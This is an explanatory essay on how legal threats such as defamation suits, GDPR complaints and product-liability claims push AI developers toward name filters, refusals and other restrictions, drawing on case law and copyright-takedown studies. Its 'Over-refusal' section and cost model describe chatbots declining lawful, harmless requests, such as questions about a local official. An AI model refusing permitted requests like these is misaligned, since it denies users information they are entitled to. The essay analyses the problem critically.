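# How litigation threats shape which people and topics AI models protect

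## How a legal threat can reach an AI model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They sometimes produce false statements presented as fact, known as hallucinations, and some of these are about real people. Wang and Musser give a few examples in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* ChatGPT generated a false account of an Australian mayor going to prison for bribery. AI output falsely described a court reporter who covers child abuse cases as an accused abuser. A search engine's AI summary merged the identities of a professor and a convicted terrorist with a similar name.

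People who find such things about themselves can complain to the developer or sue. The developer can respond by making the model more accurate about them. It can also train the model to decline questions about the person, or block the name outright, as OpenAI did with a few names in ChatGPT. Similarly, a company that faces suits over medical answers can improve those answers or withdraw them. Developers who could be sued over a false or risky answer therefore have to decide whether to make the model more accurate or silent, and for whom. If the model still makes a false accusation, it can ruin someone's reputation, but if a subject is blocked, users lose information they had every right to.

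### Forms of legal threat

A legal threat here means any step that signals to a developer that it could be liable. The mildest is a lawyer's letter. It can't compel the company to act, but it puts the company on notice, and what a company knew matters a good deal in US law. A lawsuit usually asks a court for money, and an American defendant generally pays its own lawyers even if it wins. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. Disputes often escalate from one step to the next. According to the plaintiff's complaint, as Judge Adams (2026) recounts it in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the activist Robby Starbuck first objected to Google's AI output on social media in December 2023, sent two letters that reached the legal department in the summer of 2025, and sued that October.

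People in the European Union can also complain to a regulator, usually under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR requires organisations to keep the personal data they handle accurate, and it lets individuals demand that errors be corrected and, on certain grounds, that data be erased. Individuals do not have to prove fault or damage to a reputation to use either right.

*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers across the United States. One plaintiff, a Florida pastor, blames a pulmonary embolism on ChatGPT's medical advice. Many of the prominent suits allege products liability, which holds a manufacturer responsible for injuries from a defective product without proof of fault, or negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. These claims mostly give developers a reason to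 be careful about subjects such as medicine, while a defamation suit gives them a reason to be careful about one person.

Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, argues that courts should treat such claims about ordinary chatbot information the way a federal appeals court treated a case about a mushroom guide. Readers had needed liver transplants after trusting the guide, but the court sided with the publisher because the ideas in a book are not a "product" and publishers have no duty to check every fact in them. Tone concedes that the analogy is weaker when a chatbot coaches a particular user through a particular harmful act.

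### Defamation, and why fame makes it harder to prove

The claim that best fits a false statement about a named person is defamation. State laws vary, but the usual elements, which EFF's *Defamation* takes from a standard summary of American case law, come to this:

- a false statement of fact that would damage someone's reputation;
- the statement is about the plaintiff;
- the defendant communicated it to at least one other person, which lawyers call publication;
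- the defendant was at fault, meaning at least negligent;
- the plaintiff suffered harm, or the statement belongs to a category so damaging that the law presumes harm.

Truth is a defence to a defamation claim. Lyons (2026) points out in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech, does not protect defamation, whether a person or a computer produced it, although someone must still determine who the speaker is and whether that speaker was at fault.

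Some of these elements fit a chatbot awkwardly. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same sentence for every reader, a chatbot composes an answer for one user, and the person it concerns may never learn who else received something similar. It is also debatable whether the output is a statement of fact. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case about a radio host, OpenAI argued that users who have read a warning about errors cannot reasonably take an answer as factual. Wang and Musser reply that the company also markets ChatGPT as reliable, and that people will trust such tools more as they become a common way to look things up.

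Fault is harder still to prove, because no employee wrote the sentence or read it before it went out. OpenAI relied on this point, and Wang and Musser object that it would leave a private citizen with no remedy even if the model repeated one false accusation for months and the company knew. They also object to the opposite position, that a developer is negligent simply because it knows models hallucinate, since nobody could then safely offer a chatbot. Their law-school clinic proposed a middle position, in which a plaintiff might show that a different design would have reduced the errors without spoiling the product, or that the company failed to monitor the system after release.

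How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. The rule comes from a case about an advertisement that the *New York Times* ran in 1960 in support of the civil rights movement. The advertisement contained factual errors about police conduct in Alabama, and a jury there awarded a local police commissioner $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award in 1964. Justice William Brennan reasoned, in the opinion excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *New York Times Company v. Sullivan*, that critics who must guarantee every fact will hold back true statements as well as false ones, because they doubt they can prove them in court or fear the expense of trying. A public official therefore has to prove "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

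As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), recklessness under the actual malice rule means that the defendant seriously doubted the truth of the statement and published it anyway. A careless failure to check is not enough, and spite is irrelevant despite the rule's name. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing proof. The Court had already extended the rule from officials to public figures, people whose fame or part in a public controversy invites comment, but in *Gertz* it declined to extend the rule to everyone else. The justices reasoned that well-known people can usually get their side of the story heard more easily than private individuals can, and that most of them chose public life. States may therefore let private individuals recover on a lesser showing, such as negligence. The Court acknowledged that many deserving public plaintiffs would lose under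 the actual malice rule.

The fault standard makes a defamation suit harder for a celebrity to win than for a shopkeeper. If developers still protect celebrities first, there must be another reason, such as who can afford to sue or whose complaints reach people who can act on them.

A complaint can also help a plaintiff prove that the developer was at fault. Until someone complains, a developer can plausibly say that nobody at the company knew of a particular falsehood. If the model repeats the falsehood after a letter has identified it, the developer starts to look as if it knew. Adams accepted, at the earliest stage of Starbuck's case, that letters to Google's legal department might help to show actual malice, though Starbuck must eventually prove the state of mind of the people responsible for the output. A public figure who has sent a precise letter may therefore be in a much stronger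 position than one who has not.

### Hosting other people's words and producing one's own

For most of the internet's history, American companies had a good defence against complaints of this kind. Intermediary liability rules determine when a company is legally responsible for material that others supplied. The central US rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user defames a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook's owner, Meta. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

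The protection does not cover content that the company itself helps create. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives contrasting examples. Google kept its immunity when a man complained that a search snippet wrongly linked him to an indecency case, because it had only trimmed and reformatted other people's text. A site that paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records lost its immunity because it had helped cause the illegal disclosure.

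Many lawyers think Section 230 does not protect chatbot output. Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote the law, say that it does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that generative AI creates content by definition. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh reaches much the same conclusion in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. Hallucinations are the clearest case, because if a model invents a criminal conviction that appears in no document, it is hard to argue that someone else supplied it.

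Jess Miers, then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued in 2023 for immunity under Section 230 because ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it and draws on text that other people wrote. Reason (2023) found this argument persuasive. There is some precedent for it, since two federal trial courts had held search engines immune for automatically suggested search terms, and a language model also works by predicting a plausible continuation. ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) instead urged Congress to expand the law to cover AI-generated content, for fear that lawsuits would stifle innovation.

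Miers has since changed her position, and in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) she describes chatbots as tightly controlled systems that express their developers' intentions, which makes the developers at least partial creators of the output and puts them outside Section 230's protection. She still objects to a blanket exclusion of AI. At a conference that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered, she noted that AI systems also rank, sort and lightly edit other people's material, which Section 230 has traditionally protected. This seems right, and it matters for products that both present other people's material and generate their own. An AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, quotes some web pages and paraphrases others, and may add a claim that none of them contains.

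Judges have begun to distinguish between text that a company's AI tool writes and text that its algorithms only spread. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two lawsuits against Meta over fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. The same judge ruled on both on the same day in March 2026. The judge rejected the Section 230 defence where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and accepted it where they alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. In June, the judge nevertheless dismissed the case about the AI tool under federal securities law. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, still treats the wider question as open, and the Supreme Court has not settled it.

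Developers' conduct suggests that they do not expect much from Section 230. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that the chatbot company Character.AI had tried several defences in a lawsuit but not Section 230, and Google left it out of its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case. According to Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, the federal appeals court for the western states has held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it immunity, and so has to keep litigating. Even a developer with a respectable argument for immunity may now wait longer to benefit from it.

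A developer's legal position is therefore closer to a newspaper's than to Facebook's, although a developer, unlike a newspaper's editors, can't read every sentence before readers see it.

### Where a developer can restrict a model

Nobody can check each answer in advance, so a developer that wants to lower its risk has to change the system, which it can do at several points.

- Training data: the developer can leave out documents about a person or a subject before training starts. This is slow, because a model that already exists has to go through training again, and the same facts may survive in other documents.
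- Fine-tuning: in this later round of training, the developer uses examples and feedback to shape behaviour, including when the model declines and how much it hedges.
- Written instructions: the developer places text ahead of each conversation, often out of the user's sight, and can rewrite it in minutes.
- Retrieval: many chatbots look up web pages and compose an answer from them. The developer can exclude certain pages, or turn the feature off for certain queries.
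- Filters: separate software inspects the user's question or the model's answer. A name filter, for example, stops an answer when a name on a list appears in it.

Fine-tuning and better retrieval can make a model more accurate as well as more reticent, but a simple name filter can only block. It blocks true statements along with false ones, and it affects everyone who shares the complainant's name. It is also cheap and predictable, which appeals to a company facing a lawsuit. Users see much the same refusal whichever method produced it, and usually can't tell whether lawyers, a safety team or an accident of training caused it.

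### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means that a model declines a lawful, harmless request. Suppose a newspaper has wrongly linked a mayor to a bribery case, and a model has repeated the error. The developer can correct this by getting the model to give the right account. The model would also be justified in refusing to write a fake news story about the mayor's conviction, because the story could do real damage. But refusing to say who the mayor is, or to summarise the council's published minutes because they name the mayor, would be over-refusal.

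These distinctions are not always clear. When a model says it has no reliable information about an obscure person, the answer is accurate and better than a guess if that is true, but evasive if the model has good sources and the developer has trained it not to use them. The law also varies by place, so an answer that is lawful in Texas might conflict with a valid erasure request in France. A refusal that goes further than the law requires can still make sense for the company if the lawful answer carries a small risk of an expensive lawsuit and the refusal carries almost none.

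## Why liability rewards silence, and silence about some people more than others

A person who is falsely accused may sue the developer, but a user who gets a refusal rarely has grounds to. Legal scholars studied this imbalance long before chatbots existed, mostly in connection with booksellers and internet companies.

### Collateral censorship

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for selling obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. In *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, Wu (2011) recounts the Court's reasoning that booksellers facing that risk would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones.

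The legal scholar Michael Meyerson coined the term "collateral censorship" for this kind of problem in 1995. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, defines it as the state targeting one party to control what another party says. A company that faces punishment for other people's words will block some lawful speech to be safe. Turning away a few of its many users hardly hurts its business.

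The best-known internet case is the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an anonymous ad on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received death threats and, by the end of the week, an abusive call about every two minutes. He could not change his number because he ran his business from home. He called AOL repeatedly, and later sued it for removing the messages too slowly and failing to screen out new ones.

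The court held that Section 230 barred the suit, even though Zeran had told AOL about the messages. If a complaint were enough to create liability, the judges reasoned, a service would have to investigate each one quickly and decide whether to risk leaving the message up. It could be liable for publishing a message but not for removing one, so it would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages" whether or not they were defamatory. Anyone who disliked what another user had said could create that incentive just by complaining. The ruling protected a great deal of lawful speech, but it left Zeran with no remedy against AOL, and he said AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify the person who had posted the messages.

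Fear of liability makes every speaker more cautious, but Wu argues that a company carrying someone else's words has reason to be more cautious than their author. Authors may benefit from speaking by building a reputation, warning other customers, taking revenge on a company that cheated them, or simply enjoying the chance to express themselves. The company that hosts a post gets none of these benefits, and its advertising revenue barely depends on any single post. It also runs a greater risk, because it does not know the facts and has to assess many posts quickly. Wu points out that some of the most valuable speech, such as a true report of corporate wrongdoing, is also among the riskiest to carry.

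This theory does not fit AI developers perfectly. Balkin sees no special problem when a company is liable for speech it produces itself, since a newspaper has a stake in defending what its reporters write. Wu likewise thinks a company with an original speaker's incentives should face an original speaker's liability. If a chatbot's output is the developer's own speech, as many lawyers believe, a refusal looks like ordinary self-censorship.

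But Wu's test depends on incentives, and an AI developer's incentives are closer to AOL's than to a newspaper's. A reporter who has spent months on an investigation badly wants to publish it. Nobody at OpenAI is as attached to one answer about a city councillor, or knows whether it is true. If the model withheld that answer, the company would lose a negligible amount of revenue, and the user who wanted the information would lose the most.

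### When it pays to block a name

A simple model shows whose names a developer would block if it cared only about money. Blocking a name for a year pays if

p × C > N × b + k

where:

- p is the chance that the person brings a claim that year;
- C is the average cost of a claim to the developer, including lawyers, settlements and damages;
- N is the number of queries about the person that year;
- b is the developer's gain from answering one query;
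- k is the cost of adding the block and keeping it in place.

The left side is the expected cost of leaving the name unblocked, and the right side is the cost of blocking it. The developer gains little per answer because it captures only part of the answer's value. For example, a voter who learns something important about a candidate pays nothing extra for it. The numbers in the table are illustrative, with b at one cent and k at $500 throughout.

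| Person | p | C | N | Expected cost of claims | Cost of blocking | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown person | 0.00001 | $200,000 | 50 | $2 | $500.50 | No |
| Local official whose lawyer has written | 0.2 | $200,000 | 10,000 | $40,000 | $600 | Yes |
| Head of state | 0.05 | $2 million | 50 million | $100,000 | $500,500 | No |

The developer gains from blocking answers only about the local official. A claim from the unknown person is so unlikely that preventing it isn't worth even $500. Blocking answers about the head of state would avoid $100,000 in expected claims, but the developer would lose answers worth $500,000.

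Blocking the official's name is worthwhile only because of the lawyer's letter. If the chance of a claim was one in a thousand before the letter arrived, the expected cost was $200, less than the $600 cost of a block. A letter from the unknown person could have the same effect, since blocking that name would save money once the chance of a claim passed about 1 in 400. But people who are rarely looked up are less likely to discover what a chatbot has said about them, and many cannot afford a lawyer. Under this model, blocking should therefore mainly favour people who are moderately well known and who complain. At the official's level of risk, a block would stop saving money only once users asked about the official nearly four million times a year.

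In practice k may be well below $500 after the first few blocks. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (2023), Volokh describes software that checks each answer against a table of known falsehoods. The developer would write the code once and add an entry whenever someone sent a convincing complaint. Volokh wants the software to block particular accusations rather than names, and admits that it would block some innocent mentions of a person and miss some reworded accusations. Blocking the name is cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to predict how the model might rephrase the claim.

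Keller (2018), in *Internet Platforms*, observes that the cheapest option for a company facing liability is to take accusations at face value, so it doesn't have to pay a lawyer or even a minimum-wage employee to assess them. She adds that people who might have a claim can choose to tolerate satire or harsh criticism, but a platform that knows of a legal risk has every reason to remove the material.

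Even a weak claim can be expensive to defeat, because disputes about fault often require discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence (Dallas Bar Association, 2026). In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (2023), Volokh expects companies to respond by limiting output that mentions real people, including accurate output. He worries particularly about start-ups, which cannot insure themselves as OpenAI can.

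Start-ups also have reason to block more because they have fewer users. If a small developer receives 500,000 queries a year about the same head of state, a hundredth of the number in the table, blocking costs it $5,500 and is worthwhile even if the chance of a claim is only 0.3%. A small company may attract fewer lawsuits, but it also loses much less by blocking.

Similar reasoning applies to topics. Tone predicts that developers facing broad liability will first restrict some of the most useful practical information, such as how to identify a cavity or choose chemicals to clean a bathroom, because people act on it and can get hurt. But users ask about health so often that refusing the whole topic would be very expensive. A developer is more likely to refuse a narrow group of questions, or to add warnings and advise the user to see a doctor.

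### Fame, money and access

The public-figure rule should make developers less afraid of lawsuits from famous people, whose claims are less likely to succeed and should cost less on average. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley conclude in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that a developer is unlikely to be liable for defaming a public figure unless it knew that the particular statement was false.

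A developer may lose much of this advantage once a public figure complains, as Starbuck did to Google. Volokh compares the developer to a reporter who is told by the subject of a planned story that the accusation is false. A reporter who ignores the denial and publishes anyway shows reckless disregard, even in a case about a public official. The Supreme Court allowed a finding of actual malice against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff. Volokh also thinks a model cannot reliably distinguish public figures from private ones. Precautions that a developer takes to protect private individuals may therefore make the model's answers about politicians more cautious too.

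Wealth can also make a threat credible when the claim is weak. *Libel Bullies, Defamation Victims and Litigation Incentives* (Acheson and Wohlschlegel, 2021) models a public figure who brings money-losing defamation suits to appear litigious. Journalists who expect another suit may then decide not to expose the person's wrongdoing. Whether the strategy makes sense depends partly on what publication and litigation would cost the journalists and what they stand to gain. AI developers are an attractive target for this strategy because they gain so little from any one answer.

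Some companies have paid millions of dollars to settle weak claims. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Trump Lawsuits Seek to Muzzle Media, Posing Serious Threat to Free Press*, ABC promised $15 million to Donald Trump's presidential library to settle a defamation suit that many experts considered dubious. Paramount paid $16 million over the editing of a CBS interview with Kamala Harris, and said it wanted to avoid the uncertainty and distraction of litigation. Federal regulators approved an $8 billion takeover of Paramount the same month. YouTube paid $24.5 million over the suspension of Trump's account, and the Cato Institute's *The Art of the Defamation Deal* warns readers not to assume that YouTube settles with just anyone.

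Settlements of this size would change the result for the head of state. At a 5% chance of a claim, blocking saves money if a claim costs more than about $10 million. If a claim costs $15 million, the expected cost is $750,000, while the block costs $500,500. The prediction that developers leave the most famous people alone is therefore weaker for the few who have power well beyond the ability to sue, and who may not need to sue at all. Mchangama's *Don't Jawbone AI Companies* reports that Google disabled consumer access to its Gemma model the day after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained at a hearing that the model had invented defamatory stories about her.

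### Competition and reputation

The model sets the value of every answer at one cent, which probably understates what a developer would lose by refusing to discuss a head of state. Users would notice immediately, the press would report it, and some customers would move to a competitor. If the developer blocked answers about a local official, few people would notice and even fewer would cancel a subscription. Competition mostly protects information that many people ask for, which is another reason to expect blocks on moderately well-known people.

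Some supporters of liability for internet companies have argued that bad publicity and lost customers will stop the companies from blocking too much. Wu accepts that this may help but doubts it can solve the problem, because users may have no good alternative or may not know what they are missing. Users can tell when a chatbot refuses to answer, but they may never find out that a bland answer left out a true but risky fact.

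Customers can also encourage silence. Keller notes that most well-known platforms remove more than the law requires, partly because offensive material drives away users and advertisers. YouTube changed its policies almost overnight in 2017 after advertisers threatened to leave over extremist and hateful videos. An AI developer could restrict a subject for commercial reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

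### Whether liability buys accuracy

The inequality leaves out the option of correcting the model. Suppose that for $3,000 a year the developer could improve its answers about the local official and reduce the chance of a claim from 20% to 2%. The remaining expected cost of claims would be $4,000, bringing the total to $7,000. That is far less than the $40,000 expected cost of doing nothing, but much more than the $600 cost of a block.

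The cheapest option is different for a head of state whose claim would cost $15 million. If the developer could spend $50,000 to reduce the chance of a claim from 5% to 0.5%, its total expected cost would be $125,000, much less than the cost of blocking the name or doing nothing. In this example, the model would give accurate answers about the head of state but none about the official.

These calculations treat each person separately, but better training or retrieval can reduce errors about everyone. Ten million unknown people at $2 each represent $20 million a year in expected claims. Blocking all their names would cost about $5 billion, far more than it would save, but a general improvement that halved the errors might save $10 million a year. These figures imply 100 claims a year, far more than the few defamation suits people have brought so far, so the real incentive is probably weaker.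 Still, this is the best argument that liability makes models more accurate, and the improvement would also benefit people who never complain.

Volokh worries about the cost of liability, but he also presents the case for it, which is that the threat of a lawsuit pushes innovators to design safer products. He quotes Justice Byron White's remark that most businesses have to pay for the damage they cause. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing defamation law can create this pressure by making a developer liable when a defective design causes it to publish a defamatory statement. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers companies that build products on another developer's model and bear the costs when that model is unsafe. These companies can do further safety training themselves or pay the developer to do it. The paper assumes the developer bears no liability,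 so its reason to invest in safety comes from what its customers will pay.

Without any liability, a developer would have little financial reason to correct a false accusation against someone obscure. The victim lacks the audience to damage the company's reputation, and the few users who read the accusation may well believe it. Zeran's experience with AOL shows that a falsehood can badly hurt a private person while the company best placed to stop it owes him nothing.

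But developers who spend money to avoid liability do not necessarily spend it on accuracy. Henderson and colleagues warn that if nobody can predict what a model will say about someone, liability may produce systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all. Such systems could conceal the truth about a sexual predator. Developers might also add more warnings instead of reducing errors, or avoid finding out what their models say. Even a conscientious developer takes a legal risk by training a model to stop making a certain kind of false statement, because the training reduces the harm but can also serve as evidence that the company knew about the problem.

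There may also be a limit to how accurate developers can make a model, however much they spend. Lidsky and Daves (2025) argue in *Inevitable Errors* that some hallucinations are unavoidable and that the law should leave room for them, as it does for certain human mistakes. If they are right, a developer that spends heavily on accuracy will still face some risk from every name its model discusses, while blocking a name removes nearly all of that risk at once.

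A developer's incentives therefore depend largely on what makes it liable. If it is liable for ignoring a specific complaint, the cheapest response is often to block the complainant's name. A developer that is liable for failing to use a reasonable design has more reason to reduce errors about people who never complain. Even then, a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable design would have included a name filter.

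## What studies of takedown systems found

Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied how internet companies respond to complaints about their users' posts. Most of this work concerns copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. Congress created a separate system for copyright, called notice and takedown, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A copyright owner sends the company a notice identifying the infringing material, and the company keeps its protection from liability if it removes the material promptly. The user can send a counter-notice, and the company may then restore the material after ten days unless the owner has sued.

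Leaving up infringing material can cost a company much more than removing lawful material. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield point out in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) that damages for infringement can reach $150,000 per work, while the sender of an abusive notice owes only the losses the victim can prove. Users could in theory sue a company for removing a lawful post, but companies routinely limit that liability in their terms of service.

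### Planting a text and complaining about it

For *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004), the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sent false complaints to ten Dutch internet providers to see whether they would check them. The group opened an account with each provider and posted a famous political text from 1871 by Eduard Douwes Dekker that had long been out of copyright. It then complained from an anonymous e-mail address in the name of an invented "E.D. Dekkers Society."

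Seven of the ten providers removed or blocked the text, some of them before telling the customer. Erickson and Kretschmer (2019), in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, a review of two decades of research, report that only one provider recognised that the text was in the public domain and refused for that reason. Another provider ignored all four e-mails, according to EDRi's *7 of 10 NL providers remove public domain text*.

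Researchers at Oxford had tried something similar with part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Copyright Evidence's *Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (N.D.)* dates the test to 2003. The researchers posted the text with one British and one American provider, then complained to both as the "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation." The British provider blocked the page immediately. The American one asked for the statements that the DMCA requires, including one made under penalty of perjury.

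The American provider never refused the request. Ahlert (2004), in *more on copyright takedown experiment*, says the team gave up after two e-mail exchanges, so nobody knows what the provider would have done if the researchers had been willing to lie on the form. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the American formalities worked, though Erickson and Kretschmer think such requirements may deter abuse.

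Erickson and Kretschmer add that a provider's staff can hardly be expected to recognise a nineteenth-century text. That is fair, but an unsure provider could have asked its customer before removing anything. A more serious limitation is that these tests covered only a dozen companies and measured how they handled a false complaint, not how often real people send one.

Rishabh Dara's experiment in India is closer to an AI developer's situation, because the law involved covered defamation and obscenity but not copyright. Rules issued in April 2011 gave companies 36 hours to disable unlawful material after a complaint. They prohibited anything "disparaging" or "grossly harmful," terms that no Indian statute defined. For *Intermediary Liability in India* (2011), Dara sent flawed notices to seven prominent search and hosting companies, and six removed more than they had to. One notice asked a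 search engine to drop three links from its results for "online gambling." The Stanford Center for Internet and Society, which keeps a list of studies on over-removal, notes that some companies took down material that the notices had not mentioned.

Dara also found that companies with capable lawyers tended to use their time on material that mattered commercially. This fits the prediction that a company will defend what earns it money and give up the rest. But seven companies are too few to estimate a rate, and Dara kept their names and most of his selection criteria secret. He did the work on a Google policy fellowship, and Google has an interest in weaker liability rules.

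### Reading real notices

Other researchers have examined real notices. Most used Lumen, a public archive formerly called Chilling Effects, to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the complaints they receive. *Efficient Process or Chilling Effects* (Urban and Quilter, 2006) was an early study of this kind, and Urban returned to the archive with other colleagues a decade later. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied requests about Israeli websites, and Copyright Evidence summarises their study in *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*. The Stanford list also includes a 2004 study by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York.

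| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan Center | 320 copyright and trademark requests | 47% made weak claims or faced important free-speech or fair-use defences |
| Urban and Quilter | Copyright notices to Google, 2002 to 2005 | 31% raised significant questions about the claim; 55% involved competitors |
| Urban and colleagues, web search | 1,826 requests drawn at random from 108 million, May to October 2013 | 28.4% were questionable |
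| Urban and colleagues, image search | 1,732 requests from the same months | 70% raised serious questions |
| Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren | 9,890 requests to Google about Israeli web addresses, same months | 66% did not concern copyright |

These percentages describe requests, and a doubtful request does not always lead to a wrongful removal. Goldman (2005) made this criticism in *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter*, which discussed a preliminary version of Urban and Quilter's paper with nearly the same figures. He found the results revealing but said they did not show whether companies were complying with the notices, pushing back or ignoring them. According to the Stanford list, however, the data consisted of notices that Google had acted on. If so, the 31% is a rate of doubtful removals, which is considerably worse than the same rate of doubtful requests.

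In the web-search sample, "questionable" covers several kinds of problem. About 15% of the requests did not fully comply with the statute, usually because they did not clearly identify the copyrighted work or the material to remove. Another 7.3% targeted material that might be defended as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism. In 4.2%, the targeted material plainly did not match the work. For example, a British music trade association acting for the singer Usher asked Google to remove a link to a film called *The House of Usher*.

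The 28% figure is not the share of material that was lawful, because a badly drafted request can still point to a pirated film, and more than two-thirds of these requests targeted file-sharing sites. But the figure is lower than it would otherwise be, because the researchers treated a request as valid if the material had already disappeared and nothing else suggested a problem, and because Google had withheld from the archive some of the notices it rejected.

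Google seems to have granted most of the questionable requests. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reported that the company was acting on 97.5% of all requests. Even if every refused request had been questionable, Google would still have granted about nine in ten of the questionable ones.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright* criticized the 2016 report for its funding and for relying on notices to one company. Google did help pay for the work, but Urban and colleagues say that neither Google nor their other funder directed the research or saw the results before publication. The complaint about the sample is stronger, since 99.8% of the archived requests went to Google's web search, and few companies receive nearly as many. By 2025, Google Search's volume had reached 5 billion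 requests a year, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War*, and more than 3.2 billion of the reported addresses came from a single firm that works for book publishers.

### What companies say about their own decisions

Urban and colleagues also confidentially interviewed 29 online companies and six large senders of takedown notices. Most of the companies said they removed material even when unsure about the claim. Four granted every request. One company with a careful review board described rejecting a notice as "betting the company."

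Companies with loyal user communities and a manageable number of takedown notices were more willing to resist them, partly because they feared losing their users' goodwill and partly because their staff believed in protecting expression. One company checked every notice by hand and sometimes asked the sender to withdraw a weak one, but it removed the material if the sender refused.

Companies that want stronger legal protection have a reason to tell researchers that the law forces them to take down their customers' lawful posts. But the admission also makes them look bad, and the planted-text experiments found the same behaviour without relying on the companies' accounts.

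The interviews also suggest that companies treat a complaint differently depending on who sends it. They scrutinised first-time and occasional senders the most and were less suspicious of notices from professional media companies. Members of Google's programme for trusted, high-volume senders submitted 95.4% of the requests in the web-search sample. Some companies let trusted copyright owners remove material directly.

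Small senders often misunderstand the law. Image-search takedown requests, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses, were much more often questionable than automated ones. But one individual sent 53% of the image-search requests, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without that sender, the share of image-search requests in serious doubt falls from 70% to 38%, according to *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a review of research on content moderation.

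But trust also lets many errors through. Erickson and Kretschmer describe three cases, found by the legal scholar Daniel Seng, in which notices named a company's employee as the copyright owner. The mistakes affected 380,379 requests, more than 90% of which Google granted. Most of that material may well have infringed somebody's copyright, but nobody seems to have been checking. In a later analysis of three million notices sent to Google between 2011 and 2015, Seng found errors in at least 5.5%.

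Popular material may get better treatment too. Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music parodies on YouTube and found that those with more views were less likely to disappear. This is only weak evidence about YouTube's preferences, because copyright owners decide whether to complain and can often collect the advertising revenue instead.

### Using copyright to protect a reputation

The Israeli study is the most relevant to people who want to control what others can read about them. About two-thirds of the requests concerned statements that the requester considered defamatory, inaccurate or misleading, rather than copyright. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren conclude that people used the system extensively to remove material that did not infringe copyright.

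Most of the requests in the 66% came from one abusive requester. Erickson and Kretschmer report that a single entity sent 65% of the whole sample. If all of that entity's requests were about reputation, only a few per cent of everyone else's were. The figure shows how much one determined complainant can do, but it is a poor guide to how people in general use the system.

These requesters had a good reason to use a copyright form. Goldman observes that in the United States, a copyright owner's notice has a legal force that Section 230 denies to almost every other complaint. Copyright Evidence suggests that Israelis may also have used the form because they could not use Google's form for Europeans with privacy complaints. If this is right, people with complaints about their reputation will tend to use whichever law worries companies.

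Similar abuse has turned up elsewhere. Excluding those from the most prolific sender, nearly one in six image-search requests in the 2016 report raised questions about whether they concerned copyright at all. Companies told Urban and colleagues that people sent notices to harass competitors, settle personal disputes or silence critics. In 2024, a researcher searching Lumen for the name of a Russian Olympic athlete found tens of thousands of requests from that year. *Takedowns* reports that the sampled requests showed signs of fraud and describes them as part of a reputation-management campaign.

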